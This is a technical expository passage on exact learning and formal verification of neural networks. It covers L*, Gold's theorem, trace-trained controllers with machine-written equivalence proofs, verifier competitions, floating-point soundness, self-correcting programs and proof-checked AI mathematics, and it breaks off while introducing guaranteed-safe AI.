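- An equivalence query presents a whole function and asks whether it is the target. If it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample.

Angluin described a teacher who can answer both as "minimally adequate". The teacher doesn't have to choose helpful counterexamples, since any counterexample will do.

### L* on a two-state machine

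Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, learns finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, the target automaton might accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. It needs two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. The learner is given only the alphabet, 0 and 1.

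1. L* asks about the empty string, which leads to the start state. The target accepts it.
2. L* asks about 0 and 1. The target accepts 0 but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state.
3. To find out where the second state leads, L* asks about 10 and 11. The target rejects 10 and accepts 11.
4. L* assumes that strings with the same answer lead to the same state. On this assumption, 0 and 11 lead to the start state and 10 leads to the second one. Every transition now has a destination, so L* presents the machine in an equivalence query, and the teacher confirms it.

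This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. The five answers alone do not determine the target, because infinitely many automata give the same answers. One of them agrees with the target on strings of up to two symbols and rejects everything longer. If the learner knew in advance that the target had at most two states, the five answers would be enough, because the learner could then distinguish the states solely by whether they accept.

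A target with three states can require a counterexample. Suppose it accepts the strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. It accepts the empty string and 0, and rejects 1, 10 and 11, so L* proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without a 1. The teacher might reply with the counterexample 111. L* now compares 1 and 11, which looked alike because the target rejects both. Adding a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states. L* then finds all three states, and its next proposal is right. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals for a target with n states.

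### Random tests in place of the teacher

A teacher who answers "yes" to an equivalence query confirms that the learner's hypothesis is right on every input. If the teacher has the target as an automaton, an algorithm can check this by comparing it with the learner's automaton. Nobody can confirm it from only a supply of inputs with right answers.

Angluin's substitute was to test each proposal on random strings from a distribution D. If the proposal fails a test, the failed string serves as the counterexample. If it passes them all, L* stops and returns it. For the i-th proposal, take the number of tests to be

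(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2), rounded up.

A proposal with an expected loss above ε passes this many tests with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities sum to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + ... = δ over all proposals. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the automaton that L* returns has an expected loss of at most ε under D. This is a PAC guarantee and no longer an exact one, although the rest of the algorithm is the same.

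For example, suppose the target accepts the strings that contain twenty 1s in a row, and D makes all strings of 20 symbols equally likely. The target rejects the empty string, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes a machine that rejects everything. A real equivalence query would produce a counterexample, such as a string of twenty 1s. With ε = δ = 0.01, the substitute runs 530 random tests, which have about a 0.05% chance of including that string. L* therefore almost always returns the machine that rejects everything. Its error under D is below one in a million, well within the guarantee, but it is wrong on infinitely many longer strings.

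### What input-output pairs cannot settle

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) had set a weaker standard for success. The learner receives an endless stream of examples and guesses after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It need not know when it has reached that point.

Even this is too much to ask in general. As Papazov and colleagues report, Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit from input-output pairs, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. For a learner that sees f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on in order, the proof constructs a function that defeats it:

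1. Let the values be 0 for as long as necessary. If they stayed 0 forever, the learner would have to settle on a program for that function, so at some point it guesses a program that gives 0 for the next value.
2. Make the next value 1, so that this guess is wrong.
3. Go back to step 1 and continue from there.

The learner is an algorithm, so a program can simulate it and carry out these steps. The resulting function is therefore computable, but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses about it.

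The theorem rules out a single algorithm that learns every computable function, but it does not prevent an algorithm from learning addition. A learner can succeed, but only if its designer restricts the possible target functions or gives it better information than input-output pairs.

### Choosing the examples

A teacher who knows both the target and the learner can choose examples that make the learner return the target. In the earlier example with the whole numbers from 0 to 10, where the right answer is 1 for 3 and above, training on 0 and 10 moved the cut to 5. If a teacher chose 2 and 3 instead, the maximum-margin classifier would put the cut at 2.5, which gives the right answer for all eleven numbers.

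György and colleagues prove their bound of 2d + 2 examples for any linear rule on d bits as follows. The maximum-margin classifier finds the shortest weight vector w such that

w · (x − x′) ≥ 2

for every example x with the answer 1 and every example x′ with the answer 0. Suppose it has trained on the whole domain. Only the pairs for which the two sides are equal hold the boundary in place, and w is a sum of their differences x − x′, each multiplied by a positive number. By a theorem of Carathéodory, at most d + 1 of these differences are needed to make up w. Each one involves two examples, so at most 2d + 2 examples determine the same classifier as the whole domain.

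For comparing two 20-bit numbers, d is 40, so 82 chosen examples are enough, against a threshold of 524,288 random ones.

The right set of examples depends on the learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network trained on the same 82 examples would do very badly, because too many other functions would fit so little data. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and computing a smallest one may be infeasible. The teacher must also already know the target.

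### Showing the working

A teacher can also show how to reach the answer. Papazov and colleagues train networks to imitate a grid controller from traces that record what the controller reads, writes and does, but not its internal state. They compare the networks to students who watch a teacher work at a blackboard without seeing what the teacher is thinking.

In 2025, Papazov and Flammarion proved that learning from traces avoids Gold's barrier. A learner can list all possible controllers and keep the first one that matches every trace so far. Each comparison takes finite time because a controller acts at every step. With input-output pairs, a candidate program may keep running without producing an answer, and the learner can't tell whether it ever will. But searching the list is impractically slow. They also proved that no algorithm can learn every such controller from polynomially many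 traces of polynomial length.

The new experiments therefore use gradient descent. The network's memory is a short list of numbers, 11 of them for binary addition. Each symbol it reads has its own matrix, which multiplies the memory to produce the next memory. Two more matrices are used to score the symbols it could write and the directions it could move, and the network takes the highest-scoring symbol and direction. Papazov and colleagues wrote the teaching controllers by hand. For each task, they trained the network with nine different schedules.

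| Task | Training traces | Digits in training | Digits in the final test | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | up to 5 | 1,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | up to 5 | 1,000 | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a network had to match the teaching controller at every step on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999...9 and 444...4. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps. This extrapolation is much longer than those in the earlier arithmetic experiments, and it came from very little data. Testing only random pairs would have been misleading, because all nine binary addition networks were right on them at 5,000 digits, but four of the nine failed on numbers that repeat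 a single digit.

In a fifth task, the network simulates other programs by reading a description of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) from the grid and carrying out its instructions. A network with 4,335 parameters was trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those five programs and five new ones correctly in every test at the cap of 500 symbols.

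### Every short trace right, every longer sum wrong

The training data could not have guaranteed this success, because the 14-state controller that stops too early on longer numbers also matches every training trace for binary addition.

The correct controller starts by moving right across the first number to the plus sign, in a single state. The spurious version uses four states for this part, to count the digits it has passed. If it reaches the plus sign after at most three digits, it continues exactly like the correct controller, but it stops if it meets a fourth. It therefore handles 111 + 1 correctly, but on 1111 + 1 it halts after four steps and leaves the sum untouched. A 38-state controller for multiplication, six states larger than the correct one, fails in the same way at the sixth digit.

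Raising the test cap would not solve the problem, because a controller could count to 5,000 instead of three. A network with a memory of eleven 32-bit numbers has up to 2^352 possible states, so its size does not rule out counting that high.

Inductive bias must explain why the networks did better. Papazov and colleagues also trained a variant whose matrices hold probabilities, in versions large enough to represent the spurious controllers. Five of six runs still passed the final tests on binary addition, and the same number passed on binary multiplication. This is good evidence that gradient descent from their chosen starting point tends to avoid these two rules, but it doesn't explain why. The variant also could not fit even small training sets for the decimal tasks.

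### Eight proofs about extracted controllers

To go beyond tests, Papazov and colleagues use two methods to extract a small controller from the trained network, and they prove that it is equivalent to the teaching controller.

They run the ordinary network on sample inputs and record its memory at each step. They group memories that lie close together and treat each group as a state. If a group would require two different actions for the same symbol, they halve the distance that counts as close and start again. For the variant with probabilities, they continue training with a penalty that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, then keep only the most probable transition.

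For binary addition, the teaching controller has 11 states, while the first method gives a controller with 22 and the second gives one with 17. The proof therefore has to match machines of different sizes, which it does by tracking how the addition progresses. The controllers process the digits of the second number from right to left, adding each to a running total that starts as the first number. After k digits, the total equals the first number plus the value of the last k digits of the second. For 110 + 101 (6 + 5), the total goes from 6 to 7, stays at 7 because the middle digit is 0, and ends at 11.

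The proof divides this work into 27 phases, such as carrying a 1 or returning to a marker. For each phase, it lists the symbols the controllers can read, then checks that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and enter the same phase next. This takes 50 checks for the 22-state controller. A phase can repeat as often as the input requires, so the proof uses induction to extend these checks to numbers of any length. The 182-state controller for decimal multiplication takes 1,509 checks.

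There are eight such certificates. Five are for the first method and cover all five tasks, and three are for the second and cover the binary tasks and the simulation of other programs. The certificates for the simulation task imply that the extracted controllers correctly run every Turing machine that works with binary symbols, on every nonempty binary input. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and programs check the individual transitions.

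These proofs are about the extracted controllers. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need one of two assumptions, depending on the method.

Graph stability means that no further run of the network, on any valid input, would change the extracted diagram of states and transitions. For binary addition, the diagram stayed the same from the fourth of 100 sample runs onwards, but for decimal multiplication it stayed the same only from run 1,870 of 2,000.

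The bounded leakage assumption applies to the variant with probabilities, whose memory ideally puts all its weight on a single state. Under this assumption, the memory never strays from that ideal by more than a fixed amount, on any input and after any number of steps. That amount, plus an allowance for rounding, must be smaller than the right action's lead over its closest alternative. After the extra training, the probabilities for arithmetic were within about 10^−7 of 0 or 1, but even this might not be enough over a long run. If each step moved 10^−7 of the weight away from the right state and none of it returned, the right state would hold less than 1% after 50 million steps.

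Both assumptions are universal claims, but so far the evidence for them comes from finite samples. Someone who needs a guarantee can avoid relying on the assumptions by running the extracted controller instead of the network.

Back de Luca and colleagues train an ensemble of infinitely wide networks on specially designed examples, and their guarantee covers training itself. According to Papazov and colleagues, this method requires retraining whenever the task needs more memory. In their experiments, Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks only on permutations, because arithmetic would have required too large an ensemble. Papazov and colleagues' certificates cover inputs of any length with a fixed controller, but someone has to extract the controller and prove it correct after each training run.

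In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song had trained networks to add 5,000-digit numbers and proved them correct on every input. Their training traces also marked where each subroutine began and ended, which reveals much of the program's structure. In all three projects, the researchers knew the right algorithm before training began. They have shown that gradient training can lead to an exact algorithm, but they haven't used it to discover a new one.

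### Does reliable reasoning require exactness?

If the algorithm is already known, a programmer could write it down. György and colleagues still want learning systems because people state most problems in ordinary language, which nobody has managed to capture in explicit rules. They argue that exact learning is essential because such a system must reason without mistakes once the problem is clear, for example when it applies tax law or works out an insurance payout.

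Their argument relies on the fact that one false step can ruin a deduction. If a system gets each step right with probability 99.9% and errors are independent, its chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | practically 0% |
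| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The table supports György and colleagues' complaint about systems that are merely accurate, but it does not show that the error rate has to be zero. For any fixed number of steps, a low enough positive rate is sufficient. Every positive rate eventually leads to failure only if the number of steps has no limit.

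The 37% figure also depends on errors being independent. Suppose one 1,000-step deduction in every thousand goes wrong at every step and the rest contain no errors. Then 99.9% of steps are right, and so are 99.9% of deductions. If instead every deduction contains exactly one error, at a random step, 99.9% of steps are still right but no deduction succeeds. A per-step accuracy of 99.9% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99.9%. The networks that failed on long carries suggest that real errors cluster on particular kinds of input. If so, 37% may be too low for ordinary problems and far too high for difficult ones.

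A system can also catch its own mistakes. If a checker detects 99% of wrong steps and the system retries them, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. This assumes the checker never rejects a right step and its misses are spread evenly. György and colleagues themselves suggest training such checkers, since recognising a right solution may be easier than producing one.

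### Scaling as a slow equivalence query

The usual reply is that larger models and more training data are already removing these errors. If errors are independent, a system that errs once in 1,000 steps has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, and each tenfold cut in the error rate makes that number about ten times larger. If developers keep making such cuts, their systems will eventually become reliable enough that they will probably complete a task of any fixed length, even if the error rate never reaches zero.

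György and colleagues think this process could end in exact learning if the growing training data came to include a teaching set. In Angluin's terms, users who report failures are answering equivalence queries. But they can report only the counterexamples they happen to find, so a lack of reports is like passing a round of random tests. It supports a claim about the inputs they use, but the learner can still stop at a wrong function, as L* can with random tests. Users who search for failures on purpose come closer to Angluin's teacher, although they can't confirm that no failures remain.

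Scaling may well be enough for most applications. The case for exactness is strongest where one mistake could be catastrophic or where someone is looking for inputs that cause mistakes.

### Tasks without an exact right answer

Exact learning also requires a clear definition of a correct answer. György and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as recognising images or speech, have no definition beyond the data. They call for exact learning only on well-formed problems, where rules determine which answers are correct. Their definition allows a question to have several acceptable answers, so a correct conclusion can be worded in different ways.

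The boundary of this domain is hard to draw. György and colleagues want a system to conclude from "all buildings have windows" that "my house has windows", without being told that a house is a building. They admit that it is difficult to say when such an unstated rule applies. They also concede that problems in ordinary language are rarely, if ever, fully specified, but don't consider this a fundamental issue. It seems more serious than that, because if people disagree about whether a houseboat counts as a building, no learner can be right or wrong about its windows until someone settles the question. Exactness is a much clearer goal for calculating a shipping cost from a table than for reading the customer's email.

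A learned system can make suggestions for a formal system to check. György and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. When the theorem is already in formal language, a bad suggestion can slow the search but cannot lead to a false proof. Similarly, the reliability of GPT-6 Astra's proofs about the extracted controllers comes from the checks rather than from the model that wrote them. In such cases, the learned part doesn't have to be exact. However, if a learned system also translates the question from ordinary language, a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

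### A goal that may be impossible to check

The last objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether a learner is right on every input. Confirming by testing that a network always compares two 50-bit numbers correctly would take 2^100 tests, or about 10^30. For controllers on an unlimited grid, no general algorithm can compute how long the test inputs must be.

György and colleagues reply that designing a learner that succeeds is a different problem from confirming that it has succeeded, so progress on the first is worthwhile even without the second. This is a fair answer for researchers, because a learner can be exactly right even if nobody can prove it, and aiming at exactness may lead to better training methods. But it doesn't help someone deciding whether to rely on the system. Without a proof, their only evidence is the tests the system has passed and whatever is known about its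 inductive bias, as with any other accurate network.

The researchers also propose designing models to be easier to certify. They expect natural-language reasoning to be especially hard to verify, because the same statement can take so many forms, and suggest instructing models to answer in a fixed format. Answers would then be easier to compare with a specification, but the questions could still be worded in any way.

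## How can a claim about every input be proved for a learned system?

A proof can establish that a network is correct on every input, which tests on samples can't. The proof must cover the whole domain, either by checking each input or by reasoning about large sets of inputs at once. It also needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct for each input.

### Trying every input

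A computer can run a comparison routine on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers in a fraction of a second. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and checking them all takes about 4.3 seconds at a billion tests per second. At the same rate, checking every input to a function of two 32-bit numbers would take 585 years on one machine, or about five hours on a million machines.

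For two 50-bit numbers there are 2^100 possible inputs, and the same million machines would need 40 million years to check them all. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1,888 possible versions. An exhaustive check also needs a trusted source of right answers. Ordinary code can provide these for comparing numbers, but nobody has a list of the right labels for all possible images.

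### Bounding a whole region at once

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated domain. For neural networks, a program called a verifier usually tries to do this by computing bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs.

Take the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x can be any real number from 0 to 2. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the true range is [0, 1]. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

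1. x is in [0, 2], so ReLU(x) is in [0, 2].
2. x − 1 is in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) is in [0, 1].
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, so f(x) is in [−1, 2].

This bound is correct but too loose. The output can reach 2 only if the first unit outputs 2, which requires x = 2, and the second outputs 0, which requires x ≤ 1. Both units receive the same x, so these conditions can't hold together, but the intervals don't include that constraint.

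A verifier can keep track of this by writing its bounds as formulas in x and splitting the region at x = 1. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. For x from 1 to 2, the units output x and x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so they prove that f(x) ≤ 1 there.

Splitting the region without using the formulas would not be enough. On [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Cutting [1, 2] into pieces of width w lowers the upper limit only to 1 + w, so interval arithmetic alone never lowers it to 1.

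The formulas, however, give a bound without the split. ReLU(z) is at least z for every z, so f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1 on the whole region. Modern verifiers look for straight lines, such as z here, that lie above or below each unit's output, and they split only when the lines are too loose to prove the claim.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true one. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", as interval propagation would have to do here.

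### The aircraft networks

In a large network, splitting can produce too many cases to check. Each ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative creates two cases, so n such units can create 2^n. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so any complete method probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

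To delay splitting, their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It begins by treating the input and output of each ReLU as two unrelated variables. It searches for values that would violate the property, then repairs any unit whose two variables don't match. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units often tightened the bounds enough that the rest didn't need splitting.

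Katz and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, but 45 networks could replace it and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered these insufficient because the inputs vary continuously.

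Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified range of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It also proved that 41 networks keep the score of "clear of conflict" within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took four and a half days in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory in similar conditions. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" last even if the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples were valid, but the property did not express what the designers wanted.

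### How far verifiers have come

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), reporting proofs of 1,982 properties and counterexamples to 1,182. It bounds each unit with straight lines, adjusts their slopes by gradient steps to get the tightest result, and splits the problem into smaller ones where necessary.

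Three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within 116 seconds. The original attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | What must hold | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories stay within set rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
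| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | No small change to the pixels changes the label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | No small change to the pixels changes the label | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | No small change to chosen pixels changes the label | 18 of 18 |

Some smaller networks were harder to verify than VGG-16, the largest. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves the verifier a small region to cover. The transformers have only two or three layers, but their attention mechanism is harder to bound than ReLU units. The 94% also doesn't show how often verification works in general, because the designers of several sets left out problems that simple methods can prove.

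Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The competition accepts such a report unless a rival produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already excluded images for which a search easily finds one. No rival refuted ACT, but the rules did not require it to supply a proof that others could check. Verifiers do make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which decided the fourth-largest number of problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and had none. In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked independently.

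Most of the image properties concern small regions around particular pictures. One set of problems uses networks trained to be easy to verify, one of which classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the network stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the full range. Each proof covers every input in one region, but the 66.04% is an average over a test set, like any other accuracy. A user could run the verifier on a new picture, but this would prove only that the network gives the same label throughout the region, and that label could be wrong.

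### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

The proof that f(x) ≤ 1 treats x as a real number and the arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, numbers just above 2^53 are two apart, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Computed from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network adds long lists of numbers, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

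Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. They built image classifiers to be sensitive to how the arithmetic is carried out. One was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested wrongly certified some of these networks.

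An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such extreme sums by accident, and rounding errors usually matter only when two outputs are nearly tied. A proof that a property holds with some margin carries over to the deployed network if rounding errors can be shown to stay smaller than that margin, whatever the order of operations. Szász and colleagues offer no sound verifier for deployed networks. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the hardware, such as a fixed order of operations, which the verifier would have to follow exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as an alternative.

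A more direct method is to verify the code that runs the network, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies existing software verifiers on such code and notes that they do not scale well to large networks. Rounding also affects counterexamples, since a verifier and a reference program may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned points but could not overturn another verifier's proof.

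### When a few random checks are enough

Random tests normally leave room for rare errors. Some functions, however, cannot be wrong rarely.

The earlier function g returned the numbers 1 to 10 unchanged but gave 3,628,811 for 11. Suppose a tester can't see its formula but knows that it is a polynomial of degree at most 10. Unless g(n) − n is zero for every n, it has at most ten zeros. The tester picks n at random from 1 to a million and checks whether g(n) = n. A wrong polynomial passes this test with probability at most 10 in a million, and two independent tests with probability at most one in 10 billion.

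The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, published around 1980, extends this to several variables. Let P be a polynomial of total degree d that is not identically zero, and give each variable an independent random value from a finite set S of numbers. Then P evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|.

To prove this for two variables x and y, let x^k be the highest power of x in P. Its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial in y alone, with degree at most d − k, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, P is a polynomial in x of degree k, and a random x makes P zero with probability at most k/|S|. The probability that P is zero is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, d/|S|.

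Polynomial identity testing uses the lemma to check whether two formulas always have the same value. For example, the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)...(x₁₀₀ + y₁₀₀) has 2^100 terms when multiplied out, so comparing it with another formula term by term is impractical. Computing its value at one point takes only 100 additions and 99 multiplications. Suppose the other formula also has degree at most 100, and each variable gets a random value from a set of 10^12 numbers. If the formulas differ, one test using exact arithmetic fails to detect the difference with probability at most 10^−10.

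Unlike the probability in a PAC guarantee, this one comes entirely from the tester's coin flips and does not depend on which inputs users will supply. The bound holds for every wrong formula, even one that an adversary designed, provided the adversary could not predict the coin flips. If the test passes, either the two formulas agree on every input or the test missed a difference, which happens with probability at most 10^−10.

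The tester needs to know a limit on the degree, which the tests can't establish. A ReLU network is generally not a polynomial, and it can be wrong in a tiny region and right everywhere else. For a learned function, the tester would need another reason to believe the limit holds, such as knowing that the learning system outputs an explicit formula.

### Turning average accuracy into a right answer for each input

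*Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) showed how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get a reliable answer on any input. The multiplication model of Price and colleagues is a good candidate for this method because it had less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers but failed on 2 × 2 padded with zeros.

To multiply a by b, draw two random numbers r and s of up to 100 digits. Then, keeping only the last 100 digits throughout,

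ab = rs + r(b − s) + (a − r)s + (a − r)(b − s).

The number r is uniformly random, and so is a − r, because subtracting a random number from a fixed one and keeping the last 100 digits gives every result with equal probability. The same applies to s and b − s. For each of the four products on the right, the model therefore multiplies two random 100-digit numbers, and it gets the answer wrong with probability below 1%. The chance that at least one of the four is wrong is below 4%.

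This holds for every a and b, including the padded 2 and 2. Repeating the calculation 15 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in 20 million. The result is the last 100 digits of the product, which is the whole answer for 2 × 2.

The network still gets the padded pair wrong. The correction works because it runs the network only on random pairs, where the network is known to be accurate, instead of on the padded pair. It also needs trusted addition and subtraction, so it would be pointless for a network that has learned to add.

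Blum and colleagues also gave tests that don't require a list of right answers. For example, a parity rule outputs 1 if a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Every parity rule h satisfies h(x ⊕ y) = h(x) ⊕ h(y) for all strings x and y, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. A tester can check this equation on random pairs. If a function f satisfies it with probability 1 − ε, f agrees with some parity rule on all but a share ε of strings. The tester can then use f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r), with a random string r, to find that rule's answer for any x. The tester cannot tell from this equation whether that rule is the one they wanted.

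Such methods need an equation that relates the answer on one input to the answers on random inputs. Arithmetic has many of these equations, but there is no known way to split a question about tax law into random questions.

### Checking the answer instead of the function

A user who needs one right answer doesn't have to know that the function is right everywhere. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It could support this claim with the equation

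21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071.

Both numbers are multiples of 21, so 21 is a common divisor. Any other common divisor divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it also divides 21 and can't be larger. Anyone who checks the two divisions and the equation knows the answer is right, even if the model is usually wrong.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove that their answers are correct, and test the method on computing the greatest common divisor. A fixed verification algorithm sends the model queries about its answer, then accepts or rejects it. The algorithm must accept the trained model's answers on most inputs from a distribution, which is an accuracy claim. But on every input, the algorithm rejects a wrong answer from any model, except with a small probability that comes from the algorithm's random choices.

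As with Rivest and Sloan's learner, some inputs are left without an answer, because the user has to discard any answer whose proof fails. The checker does not, however, require a list of candidate functions that includes the target, as that learner does.

Many questions have no known short check, such as whether a given move in Go is the best one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. Such verifiers could extend checking to more kinds of question, but then the guarantee depends on a learned function never accepting a wrong answer.

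### Mathematics written by AI

Mathematical proofs are the most developed case of checking individual answers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user writes a theorem in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proposed proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a mathematician or a language model, so readers don't have to trust the author. They still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the definitions, and check that the theorem is the one they care about. György and colleagues take such systems as evidence that flawless deduction is possible.

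In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Sothanaphan explains a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system had produced in Lean. Lean's kernel had already checked the argument, so mathematicians could focus on whether the formal theorem matched the problem. When an AI writes a proof in ordinary prose, experts have to read every line, and fluent writing can hide a false step. Papazov and colleagues' equivalence proofs fall in between, because programs check only part of each one.

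A formal proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one intended. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this version was much easier because it lacked a key hypothesis, which Erdős had omitted in two of the three papers where he stated the problem.

This risk grows if a model also translates the question into formal language, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, because the user must then rely again on the average accuracy of a learned function. Formalisation still greatly reduces the work of checking. A mathematician may need hours to check a long proof but only minutes to compare a one-line theorem with the original question, if the definitions are standard.

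### Verified code and tested code

A language model can also write a program, and someone can then prove the program correct. Once the proof is complete, the model's unreliability no longer matters, because the user runs the program rather than the model.

Most AI-written code has passed tests but has not been proved correct. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave a popular set of programming problems about 80 times as many tests. The share of problems that models appeared to solve then fell, with the largest drop between 19% and 29% depending on how many attempts each model had. The original tests had accepted wrong programs, and they are just as weak when used on the newer models that have since replaced those in the study.

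Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared tested and verified software in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. The researchers fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. In six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations in those parts.

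They did find problems outside what the proof covered. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out this limit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one.

### What specifications leave out

A specification can fail more simply, by leaving out a requirement. If a sorting program only has to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list is correct. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Programmers know this example well, but a complex system may need hundreds of such requirements, and proving that the system meets its specification cannot reveal a requirement that everybody forgot.

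Some tasks have no obvious specification. For example, nobody has a precise definition of every way of saying the same thing. For the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, the designers used a precise stand-in. They turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The classifier had to give the same answer throughout the box. The verifiers found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence. Other rewordings may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

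### Can AI systems that act in the world have guarantees?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proofs to AI systems whose actions have physical and social effects. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
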